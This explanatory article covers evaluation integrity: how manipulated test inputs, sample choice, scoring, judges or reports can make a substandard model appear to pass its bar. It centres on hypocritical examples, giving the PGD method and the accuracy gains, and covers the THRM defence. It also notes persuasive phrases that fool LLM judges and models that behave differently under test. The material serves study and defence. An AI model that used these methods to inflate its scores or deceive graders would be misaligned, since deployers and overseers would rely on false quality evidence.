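# Evaluation integrity under a compromised evaluator: how manipulated tests make a substandard model appear to meet its quality bar

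## How a test decides whether a model is good enough, and who controls the test

Before a company, hospital or public agency uses an AI model, someone usually tests it, and if the score is high enough, the model goes into use. Evaluation integrity is the question of whether that score can be trusted, since it may result from someone manipulating the test rather than from the model's own performance on a fair sample of the job.

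### The release decision

A model's quality bar is the score it must reach on a stated measure before anyone may deploy it. In a release test, the tester runs the model on a test set, a collection of inputs with correct answers attached that the model did not see in training, and counts how often it is right. The deployer, who decides whether to put the model into use based on the test, then compares the count with the bar. Tao, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *With False Friends Like These, Who Can Notice Mistakes?*, call this stage model verification and place it between training and deployment. They say a model that misses a criterion should not go into use. A model is substandard if its true performance is below its bar, whatever its test score.

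The first AI system that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised to make a diagnosis on its own went through a test of this kind. The system examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* reports the two bars that the investigators set in advance. The system had to catch more than 85% of the patients who had the disease (its sensitivity) and clear more than 82.5% of those who did not (its specificity). In a trial that enrolled 900 people, it reached 87.2% and 90.7%, and the FDA authorised it on those results. *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population*, published in August 2026, cites these bars as the reference point for its own pass mark, 80% on both measures, for AI systems that sort patients' messages by urgency.

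The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to test them before sale "against prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" (European Commission, *Article 9*). According to the law firm Cooley, after an amendment in July 2026 the Act's requirements for high-risk systems apply to most stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027 and to systems inside regulated products from 2 August 2028. The Act requires an "appropriate level of accuracy" but does not specify a number. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) points out that most providers may assess their own compliance. The company that sells the model can therefore also choose the metric, collect the test data, set the threshold and declare that the model has passed.

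The choice of measure can affect whether a model appears good enough. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues discuss a skin-cancer app with a claimed accuracy of 99.8%. Melanoma is rare, so an app that told everybody they were healthy could score about as well. If two people in a thousand had the disease, that app would be 99.8% accurate but have zero sensitivity, because it would miss every case.

Even with the right measure, a score predicts performance in use only if the test inputs come from the same distribution as the inputs the model will receive, and the recorded answers are the model's own.

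Even honest testers find the first condition hard to meet. A melanoma test set can be balanced by sex and by skin type and still contain too few women with dark skin to reveal that the model fails them. If the data include several photographs of each patient, a careless split puts the same person in both the training and test sets. In its *New Report* of February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the particular questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. A deployer nearly always wants to know the generalized accuracy but often gets the benchmark accuracy instead. Whether the condition about the model's answers is met depends on whose computer produced them.

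### Sampling error and tampering

Tao and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, on CIFAR-10, a public collection of small photographs in ten classes. Its clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test images it labelled correctly, was 94.4%. The test set holds 10,000 images, and a different random sample of the same size could have given a slightly different figure.

For a proportion p measured on n independent items, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). Here it is √(0.944 × 0.056 / 10,000), or about 0.0023. Multiplying by 1.96 for 95% confidence gives a margin of ±0.45 percentage points, so the true figure plausibly lies between 93.95% and 94.85%.

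All of this assumes that the images were sampled honestly. Suppose somebody secretly replaces 300 of the 560 images that the model gets wrong with images that it gets right. The score rises to 97.4%, and the same formula now gives a margin of ±0.31 points, so the doctored test looks more precise than the honest one. A bigger test set doesn't remove the bias if the same person fills it. A million images would only shrink the margin to about ±0.05 points.

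Error bars are still worth having, but testers have been slow to adopt them. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) found them "noticeably absent" from traditional question-and-answer tests of language models, and in 2026 NIST still listed poor accounting for uncertainty as a common fault. The eye-disease trial did report them. Its 95% interval for sensitivity ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the lower end was below the 85% bar. The measured sensitivity was 2.2 points above the bar, a margin of four or five people among the 198 patients with the disease. In a test of that size, anyone who can change a handful of records can turn a fail into a pass. The answer key did come from elsewhere, though, because a specialist reading centre in Wisconsin graded the reference images.

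### Five points of control

Someone can raise a model's score without improving the model by manipulating the inputs, the choice of sample, the model's answers, the scoring or the report. A "compromised evaluator" is anyone who shapes the result at one of these points dishonestly or under someone else's influence, or a component, such as scoring software, through which this happens.

One party rarely controls all of these points. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) distinguish design authority (who sets the tasks, metrics and scoring) from infrastructure authority (who supplies the computing power, data, money and access to the model). They find that the infrastructure belongs largely to the companies under evaluation or to institutions in a few rich countries. In a 2025 international exercise on AI agents, Kenya's AI Safety Institute built new tasks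 on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili, but no document records it running a model, and an institute that does not run the model itself has to trust the answers others report.

The developer usually supplies the test inputs and has a reason to favor easy ones, since a pass can secure a launch date or a sale. But the developer also gets these inputs from elsewhere, so someone else could tamper with them first. Tao and colleagues note that many teams collect test images from the internet and then label them carefully. Checking the labels by hand removes wrong labels but doesn't catch pixel changes too small for a person to see. They also imagine a self-driving car that must pass a test on a designated route, where someone posing as a road cleaner could alter a stop sign beforehand.

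Manipulating a test by choosing its sample is easier still, because every item can be genuine. A company chooses the sample for its own tests, a curator chooses it for a public benchmark, and in many audits the auditee (the company or person whose model is under test) supplies the records. *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) describes the simplest method, which is to keep only the questions that model A solves and model B fails, so that A looks far superior.

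The developer can also control the answers a tester sees. An outside tester of a commercial model often has no copy of it, and instead sends questions to the developer's servers and gets text back. A dishonest developer could reply from a stronger or more cautious model than the one its customers use, and the customers' model would then pass without being tested.

Whoever writes the benchmark's software or chooses the automatic judge controls the scoring, and the choice of scorer can affect the result as much as the model does. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) compared ways of scoring the same runs on tau2-bench, a benchmark in which AI agents handle customer-service requests. A language model acting as judge agreed with the benchmark's own scoring only 56.2% of the time, not far above the 50% expected if both had chosen pass or fail by coin toss. In one cancellation case, the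 benchmark recorded a fail and the judge a pass, while a rule-based check found that the agent had committed to the action too early. These disagreements arose without any cheating, but a vendor free to pick the scorer after seeing the results could use them to make its model look better.

The last step in a test is the report, and the maker often has a visible role in it. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) could link only 34 of the 1,357 devices to registered trials. Industry sponsored 32 of those trials, and only 12 devices had posted results, though some trials may still be running. Whoever writes the report can omit or soften a bad result. The maker of the Evolv weapons scanner had that opportunity when it helped edit the report on the scanner's test.

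A report can also mislead by giving only the best of many attempts. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) cites Meta's private testing of 27 model variants on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, before it released Llama 4. If 27 variants were equally good and their errors independent, the highest-scoring one would still score about two standard errors above its true level. An error bar computed for that variant alone would not show this inflation.

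*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, covers much of the information a reader would need to detect manipulation. Under the standard, a report should state the performance bar, whether the testers registered it in advance, how many items they used, how they chose any subset, and who or what did the grading.

An outside body can take over nearly all of this from the developer. NIST began doing so in the summer of 2026 with its Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation, which it describes as a sequestered testbed (NIST, 2026). Developers submit a model, and NIST supplies the hidden data and metrics, scores the model and publishes the results. However, participation is voluntary, and the first round covers only quantum dots, genomics and events in video. NIST also warns in its *FAQs* against expecting similar performance on new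 data, so even if everyone involved in the test is honest, the deployer still has to work out whether the test data resembles what the model will handle in use.

### Fraud, outside tampering and payment

A test can go wrong at any of these points, and different people are to blame in each case. In deliberate fraud, someone inside the process knows the model is substandard and arranges for it to pass. The deployer may be the victim or may be complicit.

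Outsiders can tamper with a test even when everyone inside the organization is honest. If a team unknowingly downloads doctored test images, both the team and its customer will believe the resulting score. Attackers have more opportunities once a system is running and its logs become the evidence. According to *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026), they can inject content into a model's outputs and so alter the data that an evaluator later relies on. The attacker usually benefits by harming someone else, for example by causing a rival to release a faulty product.

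Influence through payment is harder to identify because nobody has to lie. An evaluator who depends on a developer for fees, or for future access to its models, has a reason to choose an easier test and milder wording. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* calls this evaluator capture. It is unclear how much this distorts scores. The language-model version of the paper's simulation used only two random seeds, and the results did not support the predicted shift in market share, but there is little doubt that the incentive exists. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, write that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that draw on non-public information. They want standard terms of engagement so that companies cannot shop around for a favourable auditor.

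A test can still be useful when the model's maker pays for it, and most medical device studies depend on such funding. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* reports a manufacturer-funded study of a newer eye-screening system. The FDA had input on the endpoints and the statistics, and the investigators registered both publicly. The registration is dated 29 March 2023, about four weeks after enrolment began and eight months before it ended. A sponsor bound in this way cannot easily change the passing standard after seeing the results.

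### What manipulating a test is not

Data poisoning happens earlier, during training. NIST's (2025) taxonomy of attacks on machine learning defines it as an attack in which an adversary controls part of the training data by inserting or modifying samples. Poisoning damages the model itself, and a test no one has tampered with can catch the cruder kinds. Critics of poisoning attacks that ruin a model's general performance have therefore argued that the victim would see the poor score and stop. Tao and colleagues reply that this objection fails if someone has also corrupted the test. Research has paid less attention to that possibility because, as NIST notes, it mostly considers attacks during training or after deployment, and testing falls between the two.

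Accidental leakage of test questions into the training data, which researchers call contamination, also inflates scores. The inputs are genuine and the answers are the model's own, but it has already been trained on the questions. Contamination does not include deliberate training on the test set, which current norms often allow, according to *Benchmarking is Broken*. A model may also behave differently under test than in use, which *Evaluation Cards* (2026) lists among the things evaluators should control for.

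An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a good model fail. Suppose a classifier f correctly labels an input x, so that f(x) = y, where y is the true label. An adversarial example is then a nearby input x′ for which f(x′) ≠ y and ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε. Here ‖x′ − x‖ is the size of the change, and the perturbation budget ε is the largest change allowed, small enough that a person does not notice it and the true label stays the same. People usually worry about adversarial examples that fool a sound model already in service, such as a few stickers that make a car misread a stop sign. Tao and colleagues use the term hypocritical example for the reverse case, in which the model is wrong about x and the small change makes it right. Such an input is harmless in daily use, but it can make a substandard model pass its test.

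## Test images altered so that a failing classifier passes

Tao and colleagues posted their study of hypocritical examples in 2020 and published it at the AAAI artificial intelligence conference in 2022. The study's classifiers are tiny by today's standards, so the figures are mainly of historical interest. They still matter because they measure how much someone can raise a score by changing only the pixels, without touching the model or the answer key.

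### The definition and the method

The table shows the formal definitions of hypocritical and adversarial examples side by side, with f, x, x′, y and ε defined as before.

| | Adversarial example | Hypocritical example |
|---|---|---|
| Model's answer on the original | right: f(x) = y | wrong: f(x) ≠ y |
| Model's answer on the altered image | wrong: f(x′) ≠ y | right: f(x′) = y |
| Limit on the change | ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε | ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε |
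| Model the attacker has in mind | a good one, in use | a substandard one, under test |

Attackers who make adversarial examples sometimes choose a particular wrong label and alter the image so that the classifier predicts it. Making a hypocritical example uses the same method with the true label as the target, so existing attack software needs very little change.

Tao and colleagues used projected gradient descent, a standard method that adjusts an input in many small steps. The attack aims to lower the model's loss, a measure of how wrong it is, while keeping every pixel close to its original value. They chose the cross-entropy loss, −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the true label. If the model gives "cat" a probability of 2% on a picture of a cat, the loss is 3.9. At 90%, it is 0.1.

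A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers. With a budget of 8/255, each number may move by at most 8 of the 255 brightness steps, about 3% of the range. The attack goes like this:

1. Run the model on the image and work out, for each of the 3,072 numbers, whether raising it would raise or lower the loss. This is the sign of the gradient.
2. Move every number by 2/255 in the direction that lowers the loss.
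3. If a number is now more than 8/255 from its original value, or outside the valid brightness range, set it to the nearest permitted value. This is the "projection".
4. Repeat until there have been 20 rounds.

In symbols, each round replaces x′ with Π(x′ − (ε/4) · sign(∇L)), where L is the loss, ∇L is its gradient with respect to the pixels, and Π is step 3. An ordinary adversarial attack uses a plus sign instead of the minus.

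In *Amicable Aid*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2021) made the same reversal, but to help the classifier. They tested it on ImageNet, which has much larger images, with a budget of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 (Tao and colleagues' 8/255 is 0.031). Three standard classifiers that had scored between 71% and 77% on the original images all scored 100% on the altered ones, so the effect isn't limited to thumbnail-sized images.

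### Five models and their scores

To get substandard models, Tao and colleagues mostly spoiled the training data on purpose. They compared five kinds:

- An untrained model, with the random weights it started from.
- A model trained on noise. The labels were real, but random pixels replaced the images, as might happen with a broken camera.
- A model trained on random labels. With ten classes a random label is right one time in ten, so about 90% of the labels were wrong.
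- A model trained on poisoned images. Each image carried a small change that made another network see a different class, while the label stayed correct.
- A model trained on good data, which is substandard only if the bar is very high.

The last of these, the ResNet-18 with 94.4% clean accuracy, scored 100% on hypocritically altered test images. The alterations also raised the accuracy of the ResNet-18 trained on random labels from 9.8%, no better than guessing among ten classes, to 100%, and that of the one trained on poisoned images from 11.1% to 100%.

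The researchers repeated the experiment with three other designs. The MLP is a simple network with two hidden layers, VGG-16 is an older image classifier, and WideResNet-28-10 is a larger relative of ResNet-18. The table gives average accuracy on CIFAR-10 over five runs, in per cent, before and after the alteration.

| Training | MLP | VGG-16 | WideResNet-28-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.56 → 99.56 | 9.76 → 57.25 | 10.06 → 40.64 |
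| Noise images | 8.53 → 86.75 | 9.81 → 97.98 | 11.35 → 98.42 |
| Random labels | 9.92 → 100.00 | 9.94 → 99.86 | 10.21 → 100.00 |
| Poisoned images | 57.60 → 99.50 | 12.19 → 99.49 | 10.42 → 100.00 |
| Good data | 58.09 → 99.31 | 92.90 → 100.00 | 95.41 → 100.00 |

The oddest result is that the untrained MLP classified nearly every image correctly. The attack worked much less well on the untrained VGG-16 and WideResNet, and its results varied widely, with standard deviations over five runs of 27 percentage points for VGG-16 and 15 for WideResNet. Tao and colleagues suggest that the starting weights of these deeper networks are poorly scaled, and that training fixes this even when the training data are useless.

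They also tested ResNet-18 on three other image collections: SVHN (photographs of digits), CIFAR-100 (100 classes) and Tiny-ImageNet (200 classes). The models trained on random labels, poisoned images or good data all ended above 99.8% accuracy. On Tiny-ImageNet, the random-label model rose from 0.48% to 99.99%. The untrained models did badly when there were many classes, reaching only 7% on CIFAR-100 and 4.5% on Tiny-ImageNet.

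The size of the budget matters too. In a second set of tests, the researchers limited the Euclidean length of the overall change to 0.5, less than a third of the maximum the 8/255 rule allows. The untrained MLP then reached 73% instead of 99.6%, and the MLP trained on good data reached 89%. But VGG-16 and WideResNet models trained on good data still scored 100%.

Tao and colleagues imagine an industrial customer who requires 99.9% accuracy. All five ResNet-18 models fail on the original images. On the altered images, the three trained on random labels, poisoned images and good data score 100% and pass. From these scores, a deployer could not tell the model that guesses from the model that is right 94% of the time. With the MLP, the altered test even puts the models in the wrong order, because the random-label model passes while the model trained on good data scores 99.31% and fails.

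A deployer would probably notice the random-label model within an hour, since it gets nine images in ten wrong. The 94.4% model is the more realistic danger. Its customer expects one error in a thousand and gets one in eighteen, which could go unnoticed for a long time if nobody checks the answers. It is also the model that needs the fewest altered images to pass. It makes about 560 errors on 10,000 test images, and the bar allows 10, so an attacker can alter about 550 of the misclassified images so that the model gets them right and leave the other 94.5% of the test set unchanged.

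### Why a model that has learned nothing can get the right answers

Arithmetic partly explains why small changes are enough. Suppose for simplicity that the gap between the scores for the model's top-scoring label and the true label is a weighted sum of the 3,072 pixel values, with weights of typical size w and random sign. Positive and negative terms mostly cancel, so for an image of medium brightness the gap is around 28w. The attacker chooses the direction of every change, so these changes all add up. Shifting each value by 8/255 moves the total by 3,072 × 8/255 × w, or about 96w, more than enough to close the gap. Real networks aren't weighted sums, but they often behave somewhat like them when the changes to the input are small. Tao and colleagues connect their result for untrained networks to a 2020 theorem by Daniely and Schacham, which also shows that networks are sensitive to small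 changes before any training.

The model classifies an altered image correctly because the attacker knows the right label and writes it into the pixels in a form that this particular model recognizes. Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) remark in passing in *Unadversarial Examples* that anyone with precise control over every pixel could presumably just encode the label in the image. The score therefore mostly measures the attacker's knowledge and very little of the model's.

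An experiment by Kim and colleagues supports this reading. They raised the alteration budget until no person could recognise the pictures, but three CIFAR-100 classifiers still gave the "correct" label for 97% to 99% of them. The wolf or tractor was no longer visible, so the classifiers must have been responding to the pattern that the researchers had added.

Checking the labels cannot reveal the alterations, because the attack relies on the labels being correct. A reviewer who opens the file sees a photograph of a frog labeled "frog", and the model also answers "frog". Comparing the image with an unaltered copy would immediately expose the change, so a well-known public test set like CIFAR-10 is a poor target. The attack is better suited to newly collected images, for which the team has only ever had the altered version.

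### What the attacker has to know and control

The attacker needs the true labels, which are easy to get because anyone can look at a photograph and recognize a frog. Step 1 of the method also needs the gradient, which requires access to the model's weights. To measure the worst case, Tao and colleagues gave their attacker full access and made a new set of altered images for each model after it had finished training. Their percentages are therefore an upper range for what an attacker with less access could do.

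An attacker would also struggle to replace the image-by-image work with one pattern laid over the whole test set. Kim and colleagues tried to find such a pattern and explain why it is hard. A pattern that spoils many images only has to push each one out of its correct region, and almost any direction will do, whereas a helpful pattern has to push every image into its own correct region with the same movement. Kim and colleagues did make helpful patterns easier to find by training the classifier on specially modified data, which a dishonest developer could do but an outsider could not.

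Tao and colleagues consider a scenario in which test images are gathered from the internet. The attacker must usually post the images before the model exists, and so can't use the model's gradients to alter them. Collected images are also often resized and compressed. Tao and colleagues fed altered images straight to the model, so their experiments don't show whether the alterations would survive this processing.

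The number of images the attacker must supply is a bigger obstacle. If the attacker supplies a share q of the test set, the model gets a share e of the original images wrong, and the alteration works on a share s of those errors, the score rises by q × e × s. Someone who supplies 10% of the images for a model with a 20% error rate can add at most two percentage points. Lifting the ResNet-18 from 94.4% to 99.9% means fixing 550 of its 560 errors, so an outsider whose images are a random part of the test set would need to supply about 98% of it. Posting altered images online could help a model that narrowly misses the quality bar, but it won't raise a bad model's score enough to pass.

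The published results apply much better to an insider, such as an engineer or a data supplier, who has the finished model, the labels and the whole test set. Such a person could also use cruder methods, like swapping in easy images. Altering pixels is attractive because the test set keeps the same images, labels and difficulty (as a human would judge it), so it passes an inspection that might catch a swap.

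### Attacks prepared on a different model

An outsider without access to the model could alter the images using a substitute model and hope that they also work on the real one, an effect researchers call transfer. Tao and colleagues left transfer to future work, and the closest test since then concerns a slightly different measure.

Zhou, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *On the Vulnerability of Adversarially Trained Models Against Two-Faced Attacks*, studied robustness tests, in which the tester adds adversarial changes to images and counts how many the model still gets right. They altered the images beforehand so that the model would withstand the tester's changes. Developers had adversarially trained the models, using adversarial examples to make them harder to fool. A ResNet-18 with a true robustness of 51.7% scored 82.8% on the altered images. Changing the tester's attack did not reveal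 the manipulation, since scores stayed far too high under all four alternatives the researchers tried.

They then gave each model images made for another. In this test the ResNet-18 scored 84.8% on images made for itself and 73.6% on images made for VGG-16, so about two-thirds of the false gain carried over. It scored 71.6% on images made for the WideResNet and only 58.2% on images made for the simple MLP. The MLP, whose true robustness was 27.5%, scored only 31% to 33% on images made for the other three designs, compared with 49.9% on images made for itself.

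So the attack does transfer, at least between similar networks that the same people trained in the same way on the same data. An outside attacker may not have such a close substitute. The two-faced attack also had almost no effect on models without adversarial training. With the 8/255 budget, the measured robustness of an ordinary ResNet-18 rose from 0.00% to 0.02%. There seems to be no published measurement of transfer for plain accuracy on ordinary classifiers, the case Tao and colleagues started with.

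According to *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (2025), researchers have found that related architectures share similar perturbations, which is why an adversarial image made to fool one network often fools related ones. In most work on adversarial examples, any wrong answer from the second network counts as success, but a hypocritical example has to produce one specific label. Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2021), in *On Generating Transferable Targeted Perturbations*, call it a "challenging feat" to make an unseen model predict a chosen class. They attribute the difficulty to earlier methods' reliance on the boundaries between classes, which differ from model to model.

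The true label may be an easier target than most. Tao and colleagues altered images that adversarially trained models had misclassified, and could move them to the true label much more often than to any other fixed label. One possible reason is that a model that mistakes a cat for a dog has often detected some of the cat's features, so a small change is enough to correct it. If so, alterations made using a substitute model should transfer best to decent models that fall slightly short of the bar, and worst to models trained on random labels, which haven't learned the features of a cat that the substitute has.

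The choice of substitute model probably matters too. *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?* (2022) put the same kind of alteration into training data and got the best results when it used a slightly robust model to make the alteration.

### Stickers, toy cars and the road-sign scenario

In Tao and colleagues' other scenario, an attacker poses as a road cleaner to alter a stop sign. The attacker can't expect pixel-by-pixel changes of at most 3% in brightness to survive sunlight and a moving camera, so a physical attack needs a coarser change, such as a sticker.

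*Adversarial Patch* (2017) describes printed patches that make a classifier ignore the rest of the scene and report whatever class the attacker has chosen. The patches were meant to cause errors, but if the attacker chose the true class, the same patch would hide the classifier's failure.

Salman and colleagues built patches that help a classifier recognize images of one class. They pasted a patch at random positions and angles onto many training images of that class, and after each round adjusted its pixels to lower the model's loss. The patch also works on images that weren't used to make it, so an attacker doesn't need to know the exact photograph in advance. On ImageNet images that the researchers had degraded in 15 ways, a patch covering 5% of the picture raised accuracy by 31.7 points on average.

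They also printed patches on an ordinary inkjet printer, taped them to four household objects and photographed each object in 18 poses, with and without the patch. A ResNet-18 recognised the toy racing car in 22% of the poses without the patch and 83% with it. The eggnog carton went from 22% to 44%, the coffee pot from 39% to 56% and the toy warplane from 67% to 83%. The warplane's gain amounts to three of the 18 photographs, so only the racing car's gain is large enough to rely on.

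Salman and colleagues had an honest purpose, which was to make objects easier for vision systems to recognize. If a drone's owner paints a machine-readable pattern on a landing pad and leaves it there, the drone actually lands better. The same pattern is deceptive if it is present during the test but absent afterwards. For example, a car that can read the stop signs on the official test route only because they carry stickers may fail to read the bare signs everywhere else.

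But getting a bad car approved this way would be difficult. The attacker would need to have the car's vision model or a close substitute, know which signs it misreads, and reach those signs before the test. The patches in these experiments were in plain view, although an inspector might mistake one for graffiti. A test route also covers much more than sign reading, and a car that builds up its view over many frames is harder to fool than a classifier given one photograph. No published experiment appears to have gotten a vehicle through an official test this way. The toy-car result shows little more than that the scenario is possible in principle.

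### Language models and the wording of the prompt

Text has no close equivalent of a 3% change in brightness, because a reader can see every altered word. Nobody seems to have published a language-model version of the full attack, in which someone edits each question slightly so that a failing model gets nearly everything right. People can still choose the wording around the questions, such as the instructions, the answer format and the request to think step by step, and reports often leave that wording out.

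*Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (2025) tested six language models on seven benchmarks with five prompting methods, and compared the results with those from a standard fixed prompt. The choice of prompt alone could materially change the leaderboards. In *Prompting Science Report 1*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) found that politeness sometimes raised a model's performance and sometimes lowered it. Because the best wording is hard to guess beforehand, someone who wants a flattering score has to try several prompts and keep the one that scores highest.

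Developers seem to be doing something similar. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) studied embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for search and comparison. It compared the models' reported scores on MTEB, a public benchmark, with the range of scores the same models got with other plausible instructions. Most reported scores were above the median of that range. The paper calls this "prompt hacking" and notes that a developer may simply report the prompt that worked best during development, without intending to cheat.

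The wording of a prompt can reverse a finding. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) examined a method for reading from a model's internal activity whether the model registers that it is being evaluated. Larger models scored higher or lower than smaller ones depending on the prompt used to build the measure, and this happened in every model family in the study. Averaging over many prompts helped, but adding more test items did not, because the different prompts ranked the models differently.

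Still, these effects are much smaller than a jump from 9.8% to 100%. *Prompt perturbation and fraction facilitation sometimes strengthen Large Language Model scores* (2025) compared six models over 58 prompts on a scoring task, and the choice of model usually mattered more than the choice of prompt. One exception was Magistral, which agreed with the reference scores much better under four of the prompts than under the rest. Reporting only those four would have made it look far more reliable than it was. In *Do LLMs Know They Are Being Tested?* (2025), prompts that sounded like an exam made OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B write much longer reasoning, but the gains in accuracy were modest and inconsistent at best. A prompt can bring out ability that a model already has, but unless it contains the answers, it can't raise a network that has learned nothing to a perfect score, as the altered pixels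 did.

The closest parallel in language model testing may be manipulation of the grading. Many tests now use a second language model as the judge, and someone can push that judge towards the verdict they want. *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025) added persuasive phrases to flawed solutions without changing their content. The judges often gave these solutions higher scores, and every judge model in the study was susceptible. When the judges compared two solutions, the phrases could overturn a correct ranking, and combining several kinds of persuasion made the effect stronger. As with the altered photographs, a failing answer can pass without any change in substance, though here a person reading the solution could notice the added phrases.

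## Measuring and reducing a model's exposure to altered test inputs

An attacker who alters test images can raise an ordinary classifier's measured accuracy from 94% to 100%, but some classifiers are less susceptible than others. Tao and colleagues proposed a measure of this susceptibility, which they call hypocritical risk, and tried several ways to build models with less of it.

### Four kinds of risk

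Here, x is a random input, with true label y, from D, the population of inputs that the model will face in use. As before, f is the model and x′ is any version of x within the perturbation budget ε, including x itself. Each risk is the probability that the condition in the last column holds.

| Risk | Symbol | In words | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | R_nat(D) | the model is wrong | f(x) ≠ y |
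| Adversarial | R_adv(D) | some version of the input gets a wrong answer | f(x′) ≠ y for some x′ |
| Hypocritical | R_hyp(D) | some version of the input gets the right answer | f(x′) = y for some x′ |
| Stability | R_sta(D) | some version of the input gets a different answer from the original | f(x′) ≠ f(x) for some x′ |

Natural risk is the ordinary error rate. Hypocritical risk over all of D, written R_hyp(D), is the highest score that an attacker could give the model. Any good model has a high R_hyp(D), because the inputs it already gets right count towards it. Tao and colleagues therefore prefer R_hyp(D⁻), the share of the model's errors that an attacker can hide, where D⁻ contains only the inputs the model gets wrong.

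One identity connects the two:

R_hyp(D) = 1 − (1 − R_hyp(D⁻)) · R_nat(D)

The derivation splits the inputs into two groups. The model is right on a share 1 − R_nat(D), which the attacker can leave alone. It is wrong on a share R_nat(D), and the attacker can alter a fraction R_hyp(D⁻) of these so that the model gets them right. The best possible score is therefore 1 − R_nat(D) + R_nat(D) · R_hyp(D⁻), which rearranges to the identity.

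Tao and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with PGD-AT, a standard form of adversarial training based on projected gradient descent. It scored 84.08% on clean images and 96.92% on altered ones. The attack therefore cut the error rate from 15.92% to 3.08%, which means the attacker could hide about 81% of the errors, or 1,284 of 1,592 on 10,000 test images. A model trained with TRADES, a related method, scored 81.05% on clean images and 95.17% on altered ones, so the attacker could hide about 75% of its errors.

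This is an improvement on the ordinary ResNet-18, where the attacker could hide every error. But if a customer requires 95% accuracy, both robust models would pass on altered images, even though one gets about one in six unaltered images wrong and the other about one in five. The ordinary model would fail on unaltered images, with 94.4%.

The share of errors the attacker can hide also depends on the task. For PGD-AT, it was about 92% on SVHN, where the model was 93.37% accurate, and 47% on Tiny-ImageNet. TRADES did slightly worse on Tiny-ImageNet, at 52%.

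### Why resisting ordinary attacks is not enough

Most work on robustness tries to lower adversarial risk, which splits in a similar way. If D⁺ contains the inputs that the model gets right, then

R_adv(D) = R_nat(D) + (1 − R_nat(D)) · R_adv(D⁺)

Adversarial risk counts every misclassified input in full, whether or not a small change would correct it. Two models that make the same number of mistakes and resist ordinary attacks equally well would therefore have the same adversarial risk, even if an attacker could hide all of one model's mistakes and none of the other's.

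Stability risk does cover the hidden errors:

R_sta(D) = (1 − R_nat(D)) · R_adv(D⁺) + R_nat(D) · R_sta(D⁻)

If the model classifies an input correctly, any change in its answer is an error, which gives the first term. If the model calls a cat a dog, a small change to the input might turn the answer into "cat" or "deer". Both count as instability, but only "cat" hides the error. R_sta(D⁻) is therefore at least as large as R_hyp(D⁻), so training that reduces stability risk also limits how many errors anyone can hide.

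### How the three training methods work

Ordinary training adjusts a model's weights to lower the cross-entropy loss (CE) on the training images. PGD-AT adds an attack. It first alters each training image to raise the loss, and then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered image. The quantity it minimises is the average of

max CE(p(x′), y), over all x′ within ε of x

where p(x′) is the set of probabilities that the model gives to the labels. Tao and colleagues ran ten attack steps on each image during training.

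TRADES uses the original image as well, and minimises the average of

CE(p(x), y) + λ · KL(p(x) ‖ p(x_rev))

Here x_rev is a version of x that moves the model as far as possible from its original answer. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two sets of probabilities differ, and λ sets the weight of stability relative to accuracy.

Tao and colleagues' own method, THRM, has the same form but replaces x_rev with x_hyp, a version altered to help the model predict the right label. Suppose a model shown a picture of a cat gives "dog" a probability of 90% and "cat" 10%, and a small alteration swaps the two figures. The cross-entropy loss on the altered picture is only 0.11, because the model now gives the correct label 90%. But the KL term is 1.76, so THRM penalises the swap heavily. If the alteration had raised "cat" only from 10% to 15%, the KL term would have been about 0.01.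 In effect, the KL term trains the model to keep its wrong answer when the input is altered to help it, while the other term trains it to give the right answer on the original.

The table shows results for ResNet-18 models on CIFAR-10 with the 8/255 budget, in per cent.

| Training | λ | Clean accuracy | Altered accuracy | Errors an attacker could hide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0 | 94.38 | 100.00 | 100.0 |
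| PGD-AT | n/a | 84.08 | 96.92 | 80.7 |
| TRADES | 1 | 88.13 | 98.88 | 90.6 |
| TRADES | 20 | 75.74 | 90.23 | 59.7 |
| TRADES | 100 | 65.82 | 79.30 | 39.4 |
| THRM | 20 | 86.15 | 97.47 | 81.7 |
| THRM | 40 | 81.19 | 94.18 | 69.1 |
| THRM | 100 | 73.65 | 85.85 | 46.3 |

Reducing hypocritical risk lowers clean accuracy. At THRM's heaviest setting, the share of errors that can be hidden falls to 46%, but clean accuracy drops by 21 points. When clean accuracy is about equal, THRM usually leaves fewer errors that can be hidden than TRADES does, but its models are weaker against ordinary attacks. The THRM model with λ = 40 had only 40.8% accuracy under such an attack, compared with 53.3% for a TRADES model with similar clean accuracy.

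The last column makes the defences look better than they are. Altered images add 5.6 points to the ordinary model's score and between 11 and 14 points to every robust model's score in the table, because robust models make more mistakes that the alterations can hide. The defence does limit how high the faked score can go. No attack of this kind got the THRM model with λ = 100 above 86%, so it would fail a 95% bar even on altered images, but it would also fail on unaltered images, where its accuracy is 74%.

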